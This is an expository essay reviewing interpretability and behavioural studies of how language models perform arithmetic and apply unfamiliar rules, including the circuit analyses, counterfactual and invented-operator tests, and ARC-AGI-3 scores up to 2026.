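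The simplest method is to read activations with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict some quantity from them. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to detect carries in three-digit sums. The probes detected carries at every decimal place almost without error by about the nineteenth of the model's 32 layers. So the activations contain information about carries, but the model may not use it. The digits in the prompt already determine every carry, so the probe may be doing part of the calculation itself.

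Altering activations gives better evidence. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used a method called activation patching. They ran a model on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and stored its activations, then ran it on "226 – 68 =" with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the probability of 158 falls, or that of 38 rises, the component matters for the answer. In a related method, ablation, researchers set a component's activation to zero or its average, which removes what it would have contributed to that particular sum.

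To check that a circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance survives. Nikankin and colleagues define this faithfulness as

F = (S_circuit − S_none) / (S_full − S_none)

Each S is the model's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any answer. S_full comes from the intact model, S_none from the model with every component ablated, and S_circuit from the circuit alone. If these are 1, 0.5 and 0.98, the faithfulness is 0.96.

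Such tests can show what mechanism a model uses on the inputs that researchers try, but not that its outputs are right on all inputs. Most of the studies below select prompts that the model answers correctly, to isolate the successful computation. A circuit can therefore be perfectly faithful even if the model makes many mistakes.

### Addition on a circle

The clearest procedure found in a trained network performs modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 ordered pairs. Each number was a separate token with no digits, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5.

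The network learned to place the numbers around a circle. For a modulus p and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/p. The network first turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It then combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

This adds the two angles. Finally, every candidate answer c gets the score

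cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4. The number 5 sits five sevenths of the way round the circle, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97 for their sum, which is the position of the number 2. The scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
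| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

A cosine reaches 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here this requires 9 − c to be a multiple of 7, and among the candidates only c = 2 qualifies.

All these values are continuous, and a real network computes them with small errors. But the answer is whichever candidate scores highest, and the runners-up are 0.38 behind, so every score could be off by 0.18 and the answer would still be exactly 2. Choosing the highest score turns approximate scores into an exact answer, as rounding does.

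With p = 113 and k = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.9985, which leaves almost no room for error. The trained network avoids this by adding the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five cosines equal 1 at the right answer, but they mostly differ from one another at wrong answers. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

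Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with their formulas. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with this sum reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3 per cent. When they instead removed the part of the neurons' output that carries these sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

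This is much stronger evidence than Gray's fitted formula for the XOR networks, because here the formulas also match the intermediate steps. The network has a general rule in the sense used so far, because it treats all pairs alike and gives the right answer for nearly all the pairs outside its training set. The domain is finite, so the researchers could check every one of these pairs. But the rule covers only this domain, because the network has no token for 113 or any larger number, and its angles don't work for any other modulus.

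### A delayed jump

The network didn't start with this rule. It soon got every training pair right but did poorly on all others, and its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues knew the final mechanism, so they could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes the network didn't use these frequencies, so it must have stored the training pairs in some other way. From then until about pass 9,400, it used them more and more, though its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, when the stored pairs disappeared.

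They attribute the jump to weight decay, a common training method that keeps shrinking all the weights. The circle method gets the same answers with smaller weights than storing the cases requires, so weight decay favours it. The networks never made the jump without weight decay or a similar constraint, and with enough training data there was no delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats the jump as the result of competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

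So a single network, trained on the same pairs throughout, first memorized them and later learned a rule, and its accuracy on those pairs was perfect at both stages. However, it was trained on nearly a third of all possible inputs, thousands of times each, and no body of text could cover six-digit sums that thoroughly.

### Finding the right coordinates

Networks trained on modular addition don't always learn the same circuit. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce a different one.

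Researchers looked for a few key frequencies in networks that had learned modular multiplication, but found that the networks used every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which the numbers were arranged. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 9. Because 3⁶ equals 1, the exponents repeat every six, and 9 counts as 3. The product is therefore 3³, which is 6, the remainder of 20 after division by 7. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, the network's mechanism again consisted of a few clear frequencies.

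Anyone who had stopped at the first analysis might have concluded that the network had no tidy procedure. This is a reason to be cautious about similar conclusions for language models, which are much larger and learned arithmetic as a small part of their training.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues drew such a conclusion after studying the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, on prompts with two numbers and one of the four basic operations. In their main case, the 8-billion model, the numbers and results lay between 0 and 1,000 so that each was a single token. The circuit they found in this model had an average faithfulness of 0.96. It needed about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, in each middle and late layer.

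Many of these neurons followed simple patterns. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even or fell within a certain range. On "226 – 68 =", several such neurons each raised the score of 158 a little, and together made it the highest. A program that compared each neuron's behaviour with a list of patterns could classify 91 per cent of the important neurons.

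The researchers then disabled each type of neuron in turn. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on prompts that fit that type's pattern, and by less on other prompts. In Pythia, disabling 25 neurons per layer, chosen to suit each prompt, reduced accuracy almost to zero. In versions of Pythia saved during training, the same kinds of neurons already produced the answers at the earliest point when the model was good at arithmetic, and their number grew gradually. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

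The faithfulness of 0.96 shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right components, but not that their labels describe everything those components do. They switched neurons off without substituting the rules they had named, whereas Nanda and colleagues replaced the neurons with formulas and the network still worked. Nikankin and colleagues also concede that they chose the patterns from ones people can recognise.

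The heuristics also do not explain the model's mistakes very well. The prompts that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than those it got right, although the researchers had expected wrong answers where too few heuristics applied. The only difference in the expected direction was that the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support when the model was wrong.

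### Rotation, rough size and last digits

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion about three medium-sized models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which goes round in circles while its height increases with the number. If one of these circles repeats every ten numbers, for example, numbers with the same last digit share a position on it. They propose that the models combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, much like the network of Nanda and colleagues.

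Kantamneni and Tegmark altered activations to trace the addition to particular layers. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. At some layers, a helix with nine adjustable values described the activations better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. They regard the helix for the sum as compelling evidence of rotation.

The evidence for the helix is good, but the inference from helix to rotation is less certain. A helix for a + b shows the form of the result, and computations other than rotation could produce the same form. IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, reports in a summary of the work that GPT-J, one of the models, got only 80.5 per cent of two-digit sums right. Exact rotation would get them all right, so at least part of the mechanism must be faulty.

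Some other findings fit a mixture of rough and exact computation. In 2024, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reported that the blocks of neurons mainly estimate how large the answer is, while attention layers mainly work out properties such as whether the answer is even. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used graphs that trace how internal features influence one another, and found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On two-digit sums, one path estimates the size of the answer while another finds its last digit exactly.

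Two such paths can together give an exact result. For 47 + 38, suppose the first path places the answer somewhere from 81 to 90. The second uses only 7 + 8 to get the last digit, 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 85. If the estimate is too far off, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten.

### One digit at a time

A fourth account is closer to the school method. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, mainly in the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and in OLMo 2, another open model. They used three-digit additions and subtractions without carrying or borrowing.

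In one example, the model's normal answer to 347 + 231 is 578. The researchers took the activations of the supposed units circuit from another sum, 261 + 512 = 773, and inserted them. The answer changed to 573, with the last digit of the second sum and the other digits of the first. On 200 such pairs of additions, this kind of swap produced exactly the intended answer at the following rates:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
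|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Swapping an unrelated set of neurons would rarely change one digit and leave the other two alone, so the digits have partly separate mechanisms. But many swaps failed, even though the reported results use the best setting for each circuit. The circuits are also large. In the smaller Llama model, about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer belong to at least one.

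Tests without carries avoid the hardest part of addition. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues inserted units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. The swap favoured 572 over 582: the last digit changed, but the carry usually didn't reach the tens digit. They suggest that another mechanism handles carries. Yan's probes detected information about carries in a model of the same family, but didn't identify which components use it.

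In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested where in the prompt Llama-3-8B does arithmetic. They stopped the tokens from exchanging information about the particular sum for nearly half the layers, then let the last token collect it from the others during only two layers. On sums of three numbers from 0 to 100, this reduced model kept 99.5 per cent of the full model's correct answers. So the model doesn't have to add the first two numbers at an earlier token and pass the result on. Under the same restriction, it kept only 71 per cent of correct products and 31 per cent of correct answers to problems of the form A − B + C, so the finding doesn't apply to all of the model's arithmetic.

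### Whether partial rules add up

The four accounts look less contradictory if simple rules can work together as one procedure. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron indicates that the result is between 150 and 180, others that it ends in 8, and others that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two conditions leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158. Together, rules that cannot subtract individually give the exact answer, as single-digit sums and carrying do in the school method.

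Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristics are fragments of digit circuits. They examined the neurons most sensitive to each digit and found one in the units circuit that responded to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit that responded to results from 900 to 999. The comparison was small and informal, but the findings fit the idea well, because the last digit determines whether a number is even and the hundreds digit determines whether it is at least 900.

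The objection to Nikankin and colleagues is therefore serious. Finding simple rules in single neurons doesn't show that the whole circuit lacks a general procedure, just as a pupil who has memorised 7 + 5 = 12 may still know how to add. The question is whether the rules cover every case and combine correctly. The models studied made mistakes even within this small range, so their rules sometimes failed to do this. The mistakes could come from a general procedure with noisy parts or from a collection of rules with gaps.

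### Symbols, words and code

A mechanism that treats all additions alike should work for the same sum in different forms. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. They presented problems with numbers from 0 to 999 as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons that mattered for each form.

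The most important neurons were largely the same in all three forms. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and declined further down the ranking. For addition and subtraction, with the attention heads and earlier layers left intact, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the performance, while removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed it. When the researchers sorted the shared neurons by the patterns they respond to, the categories overlapped substantially across the three forms, but only 30.6 per cent of neurons had exactly the same categories in all three.

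Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved in one form but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent of those in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that such failures come from different activations in one shared circuit, rather than from separate circuits.

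The high recovery rates show where the answer is, but not necessarily where the failed run went wrong. In the successful run, the model has already worked out the answer to the same problem by the time these late neurons help to write it, so copying their activations may simply copy the answer. The failed run may have gone wrong earlier, for instance when the model picked the numbers out of a story.

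Sharing neurons also doesn't make a model equally reliable in every form, since a general mechanism can still give wrong answers when it gets poor inputs. On the same 2,520 multiplications, the largest of the three models was right 96.9 per cent of the time in code, 75.4 per cent in symbols and 65.3 per cent in word problems.

### Explaining a method and carrying it out

Zhang (2025) argues in *Comprehension Without Competence* that language models can state procedures they cannot execute. When Zhang asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered that 9.11 is larger and gave their difference as 0.21. The model correctly described how to compare decimals when asked for the method.

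Zhang's explanation has three parts. First, a token's internal representation averages over all its uses, so "9.11" keeps associations with a date. (Given "9.11 is a", the older model LLaMA2-7B-chat continued with words such as "day" and "tragedy", while "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal".) Second, attention can only form weighted averages of its inputs, so the neurons have to produce the answer. They can't multiply exactly, so training makes them store patterns. Third, training treats an explanation of a method and a worked calculation as two unrelated texts to predict, so the explanation never guides the calculation.

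To support the last point, Zhang took 250 arithmetic problems and wrote each as an instruction, an equation and a short story. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, the representations of the instructions clustered well apart from those of the equations and stories. This is weak evidence, because the instructions also differ from the others in wording and purpose, and any useful representation of text would separate them. Zhang also didn't alter the representations to see whether the answers changed.

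The argument that neurons must store patterns is also too strong. Nanda and colleagues' network also had attention and a block of neurons and was trained to predict a single answer token, but it learned a rule that worked on pairs it had never seen. Zhang could reply that it learned only arithmetic, so its numbers had no other associations. The problem would then come from training on mixed text rather than from a limit of the architecture. A network's inability to multiply exactly also matters less than it seems, because rounding can remove small errors within a fixed range.

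The example of 9.9 and 9.11 also counts partly against the thesis. Claude Sonnet 4 compared the two numbers correctly while explaining the method, so it could carry out the procedure when it wrote down the steps, much like the transformer that György and colleagues trained on deduction. Zhang regards written steps as a way around the limitation and confines the claim to models that answer without them. Within those limits, the gap between explanation and immediate answer is real, so a correct explanation from a model is poor evidence that its next answer will be correct.

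### Evidence that would decide between the accounts

A model's errors could help show how it adds. For 347 + 415, a model that loses a carry between separate digit circuits gives 752 instead of 762. A model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could as easily give 772 as 752. If the model relies on a collection of rules with gaps, its errors should cluster around particular numbers, whether or not there is a carry. To test this, researchers would have to predict those numbers from the circuit before looking at the model's answers.

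A more demanding test would replace a language model's neurons with the rules that supposedly describe them, as Nanda and colleagues did with their model. There are 500,500 ordered pairs of whole numbers with a sum of at most 999, few enough to test them all. An accurate description should reproduce the model's right answers and most of its wrong ones. The rules would not amount to addition, even on this range, if they failed on the same sums as the model. If they got every sum right, the model's mistakes would come from noise in applying them.

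Neither test would show what happens with longer numbers. The studies of Llama 3 stop at about 1,000 because the model splits larger numbers into several tokens and has to produce the answer in pieces. A circuit for three-digit sums may be one part of a longer procedure for adding these numbers, or it may not help with them at all.

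## Tests of released models on unfamiliar rules

Researchers could trace the arithmetic inside Llama 3 because Meta publishes the model's weights. Outsiders can't examine the weights or search the training text of many of the most widely used models, but they can give such a model two tasks that need the same reasoning, one familiar and one unfamiliar. If the model relies on remembered cases, it should do worse on the unfamiliar one.

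### The same task in two versions

Addition in base ten and addition in base eight differ only in when a column carries. A researcher can give a model 100 sums in base ten and 100 equally long sums in base eight, then compare its accuracy on the two sets. A large gap suggests that the model's method depends on something particular to base ten.

A gap can also appear because the familiar sums are in the training text and the model remembers the answers. Once researchers publish the unfamiliar version, it may enter the training text too, and the gap then shrinks although the model is no better at new rules. A model can also miss the change of rule and answer in base ten. The researcher can check for this by first asking which number follows 7 in base eight (it is 10). Unfamiliar problems also tend to need longer answers, so a length limit cuts off more of those answers.

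Without any of these problems, the unfamiliar version may still be harder for everyone, because people make more mistakes in base eight too. A fair comparison therefore needs people's scores on both versions:

excess drop = (M₁ − M₂) − (P₁ − P₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the model's accuracy on the familiar and unfamiliar versions, and P₁ and P₂ are people's. Suppose a model falls from 98 to 85 per cent and people fall from 95 to 80. The excess drop is 13 − 15 = −2 points, so the test gives no reason to think that the model depends on familiarity more than people do. This comparison is relevant to whether the model has a general rule, but a user who needs correct sums in base eight still gets a wrong one 15 per cent of the time.

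### Results from 2023 and 2024

Three early studies popularized such comparisons. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues changed the usual assumptions of familiar tasks, such as the base used in arithmetic, and found that models' accuracy dropped substantially. McCoy and colleagues found in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that models did worse on rare tasks and when the correct answer was improbable text. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned a popular set of school word problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Adding one irrelevant clause lowered some models' accuracy by as much as 65 per cent.

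The lookup-table theory predicts such results. But most of the models in these studies were built before developers trained models to reason at length in writing. On tests of the same design, newer models have much smaller gaps, and sometimes none, though the remaining gaps need explaining.

### Football with the scoring reversed

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) used a penalty shoot-out as its familiar task. Two teams take five shots each, and the model reads a short commentary and names the winner. The researchers then altered the rules and tested 14 released models on 100 matches under each set.

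Some of the alterations change only the words. If teams earn cars or ice cream instead of points, or shoot a net at a ball, a model that ignores the change still names the right winner. Other alterations reverse the result, by giving a point for a miss or the victory to the team with the lower score. A model that applied the ordinary rules of football would then be right only when the match was a draw. If every shot is equally likely to hit or miss, about 25 per cent of matches are draws.

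| Average accuracy | Ordinary rules | Misses score | Lowest score wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 models trained to reason at length | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 cheaper models without this training | 98.8% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| 7 more expensive models without it | 93.7% | 84.6% | 91.0% |

The lowest result was 48 per cent, for Google's Gemma 2 27B when the new rule was that misses scored. This is still well above the 25 per cent a model would get by ignoring the rule and the 33 per cent it would get by guessing among the three possible answers. All the models therefore used the new rule at least some of the time, and most used it nearly always.

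A perfect score on 100 matches doesn't prove that a model applies a rule exactly. When Albright and colleagues put three solved matches before the question, DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models with perfect scores, fell to 88 per cent under the rule that misses score. They don't know why. Adding the solved matches lowered scores nearly as much under ordinary rules, where the average over all models fell from 96.4 to 84.6 per cent, so the unfamiliar scoring didn't cause most of the drop.

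The researchers assume, without having tested it, that people find these games easy. The assumption seems safe for a task that only requires counting to five.

### Operators with invented names

The football example doesn't show whether a new rule is hard in itself or only because the old one interferes. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, avoided this problem by inventing operator names with no prior meaning. Each operator takes two true-or-false values and returns true or false. The prompt lists the result for all four possible pairs. BLIF, for example, is true only if the first value is true and the second is false.

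The model then has to work through a chain of operations. If A is true, B is false and C is true, evaluating (A BLIF B) BLIF C takes two steps. A BLIF B is true, and true BLIF true is false. The chains contained up to ten operations. For comparison, the researchers used the same kind of chain with familiar operators such as AND and OR. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | Familiar, 5 operations | Invented, 5 operations | Familiar, 8 operations | Invented, 8 operations |
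|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 94.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5% | 87.5% | 94.5% | 66.5% |

Three of the five models did as well with the invented operators as with the familiar ones. All five answered at least 96 per cent of single-operation problems correctly, so they could apply the definitions.

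One operator, ZENT, has the same four results as XOR, a familiar function. Llama got 96 per cent right with ZENT at eight operations, so an odd name alone didn't prevent it from applying the function. It did worse with less common functions, where it often failed to use a method that it had. For one of these operators, in chains of nine, its correct answers averaged 340 tokens and its wrong ones averaged two.

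GPT-4o also answered in two ways, often skipping steps for operators with familiar names that it wrote out for those with unfamiliar names. With five operations, it wrote an average of 141 tokens for familiar operators and 343 for invented ones. Part of that difference comes from the operators themselves, because a chain of ANDs is true only if every value is true, so it needs no step-by-step working. XOR and ZENT are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in name. GPT-4o used 187 tokens for XOR and scored 98 per cent, compared with 357 tokens and 100 per cent for ZENT.

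In an early version of the experiment, Rao and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens, and GPT-4o scored 98 per cent on XOR but 44 per cent on ZENT. The gap disappeared when they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, which shows that a short length limit can make a model seem worse at a task than it is.

GPT-4o also did badly when it wrote too little. On chains of two TARNs (TARN is true only if both values are false), it answered in about five tokens and got 36 per cent right. On the longer chains of three, it wrote about 321 tokens and got 98 per cent right. In a separate run, asking it to show its reasoning raised its score on the shorter chains from 33 to 100 per cent. So the model could look up each result, write it down and use it in the next step, which works for any operator the prompt defines. Whether it did so depended on the prompt and the problem.

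On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers out of 450. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last step came out as true, but the model gave its final answer as false. When the researchers showed it the same text in a new conversation and asked what the last step had computed, it answered "true" every time. With a prompt that made it name each row of the table as it went, the model made none of these errors on 300 new problems.

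This is a general rule with wrong outputs, as with the person who dropped a carry. Her errors would go in any direction, but all of these changed true to false. For anyone who relies on a model, checking the reasoning doesn't replace checking the answer.

### Real people and invented ones

Tests can also use unfamiliar facts. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They then made ten versions of every article with invented names, dates and numbers, making sure that totals still added up and events stayed in order. One question might be how many years passed between a company's founding and its first factory abroad. With an invented company and invented years, the answer changes, but finding it still requires the same kind of subtraction.

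All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best results, but its accuracy fell from 95.67 to 92.30 per cent. Its error rate therefore rose from 4.33 to 7.70 per cent, which is 1.78 times the original rate. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the facts, the nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points.

The models almost never gave the real answer from memory instead of using the invented text. Among wrong answers to the reasoning questions, only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent matched the real answer. Memory may still have helped with the real articles, where a model can misread a date but recall the correct answer.

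Two other results make it doubtful that the changes mainly affected reasoning. Accuracy also fell on questions that only required finding a stated fact, significantly in six of the nine models. When the answer was the same in both versions, only three models did significantly worse on the reasoning questions. Part of the difficulty seems to be producing an unfamiliar answer, as McCoy and colleagues would expect, though questions whose answers stay the same when every name and date changes may also be easier to guess.

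Writing out the steps closed the gap in the stronger models on the invented operators, but not on the articles. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of a small open model, OLMo 3, and found that the one trained to reason at length scored 15.0 points higher on the real articles and 12.6 points higher on the invented ones, so the gap between the two kinds of article grew. A chain of operators gives the model everything it needs in four lines, but with an article the model must first find the relevant facts, and writing out the steps can't correct a fact it picked up wrongly.

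Models were least accurate on texts in which the researchers had replaced about half the real names and numbers with invented ones. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers replaced all of them. Models seem to make more errors when a document contradicts what they learned in training about a familiar subject than when the subject is new to them. Documents that contradict older information are common, such as a company's revised price list.

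### Recovering a function from examples

In the tests described so far, the prompt contained the rule or the facts. DeLosh's students had to work out the rule from examples. Researchers have also tried this with language models, giving them the examples either in further training or in the prompt.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 further on 96,000 short prompts about 19 simple functions of whole numbers, such as x + 14 or x divided by 3 and rounded down. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name, and a typical prompt gave one input and asked for the output. No training example defined a function. The researchers then asked the model what each name stood for, without giving it examples in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning.

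The model wrote a correct definition for most of the simple functions. It could also invert them, giving the input that leads to a stated output, although it had not been trained to do this. It had difficulty defining functions that both multiply and add, and applying one function to the result of another. On the second task, it beat the baseline by only 6 points, although its training had included such combinations of other functions.

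The inputs ran from −99 to 98, and each input-output pair appeared about 13 times in training, so memorizing a table would have been enough to do well there. But a table of outputs doesn't contain the phrase "x + 14", so the model had connected the new name with a function it could already describe. This counts against the idea that further training only stores cases. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn a new function, because addition and division were common in its earlier training. The model also did well when Treutlein and colleagues tested less common functions such as x + 883, although that function only uses a new number in a familiar operation.

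Prior knowledge plays a similar role when the examples are in the prompt. Siddiqui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating LLMs’ Capabilities as Functional Approximators*, concluded that models are relatively weak at finding patterns in raw data but excel at using what they know about the subject. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured how much that knowledge helps. They gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, rows of numbers from 20 scientific datasets and asked them to predict a missing value, with the columns either labeled with their real names or left unnamed.

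They scored predictions by R², which compares a predictor's squared errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing ȳ. The column names raised the median R² by 0.343 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100. When the researchers attached the names to the wrong columns, the gain at five examples shrank to 0.046, so the models were using the meaning of each column's name, not just the general subject.

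Some prompts gave examples that fit more than one function. For example, current equals voltage divided by resistance, but if voltage and resistance are equal in every example, the current is always 1 and resistance divided by voltage fits equally well. In these tests, the models' predictions followed the variable names, and swapping the names reversed the predicted relation. As Ma and colleagues added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved gradually towards the examples. In four of the five models, this shift was consistent with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for combining a prior belief with evidence.

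György and colleagues proved that when a learner's examples fit two functions, it needs a preference to choose between them. These models have a preference learned from human text, and in science it is usually right. But it will lead a model to the wrong function if a dataset departs from the textbook and has few examples.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen-3 family on random curves, some smooth and some jagged, that had no subject matter or column names to hint at their shape. The researchers gave the models up to 49 noisy points from each curve and compared their errors with those of two other methods. One simply copied the output of the nearest example. The other was Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that was close to the best possible here because the researchers set it up using how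 the curves were generated. The models did much better than the copying method and, with enough examples, came near Gaussian process regression.

The copying rule is a weak baseline. The noise and the curves each had a variance of 0.001, so copying one noisy output to predict another gives an average squared error of at least 0.002. Always predicting zero, the average height of the curves, gives an error of exactly 0.002. Coming close to the statistical method is more impressive, at least for the smoother curves, where there is more to learn. But that method also interpolates, and the test points came from the same range as the examples. Akata and colleagues showed that language models can approximate well from examples in a prompt. Their test could not have shown exact learning, because no method can recover a random curve exactly from noisy points.

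### Games without instructions

The paired tests change one element of a familiar task. Another approach is to build tasks that resemble nothing people have published. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) does this with simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to work out what its few actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

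To check that the games differed, the designers compared the programs that solve them. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. The designers also rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation keeps the other 110 private for testing, and made them harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

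For the benchmark's human baseline, ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. The foundation's statement that people can solve all the games therefore means only that some people solved each one, and a typical person might not solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

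S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the player's number, with a cap for players who are faster than people. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent for the level. Later levels count for more, so that in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent after a later revision of the results. A player could get roughly that score by completing the first level of four of the 55 test games at human speed and nothing else. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent, according to the foundation's report *Claude Opus 5*. In September, the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, each with a different harness, the software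 that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's own method of managing the context, the text the model can draw on when it chooses a move.

The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models, but quite different records can produce it. A player would get 62.7 per cent by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and never finishing the others. Far fewer records can produce the higher figure. Levels come in a fixed order, so a player who fails any level also misses the last and most valuable one. In a game of ten levels or fewer, that takes at least 18 points off the score for the game, and a third of a point off the average over 55 games. If no game has more than ten levels, an average of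 99.9 per cent therefore means that the model finished every level of every game.

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of dozens of games that it had no instructions for, which refutes the claim that systems trained to imitate text must fail whenever the structure is new. If the model did this by approximation, then approximation can extend to new rules.

A defender of the claim could question whether the games were new to the model. The foundation thinks that developers, perhaps unintentionally, trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's usual numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. Developers have had the 25 public games since March and could have produced thousands of imitations. This might explain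 much of the rise, but it is harder to explain all of it this way, because the foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones, and familiarity with the format doesn't reveal the goal of a new game.

The harness makes it harder to say what the score measures. Before the release, researchers built harnesses around a few of the public games and tried them on the others. On one game Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one, while on another it scored 0 per cent either way. Its designers had built their understanding of certain games into that harness. OpenAI's context management instead affects what the model can remember, but it still accounts for a 37-point difference in the same model's score on the same day. A person using the model with the standard harness would have had the less capable system.

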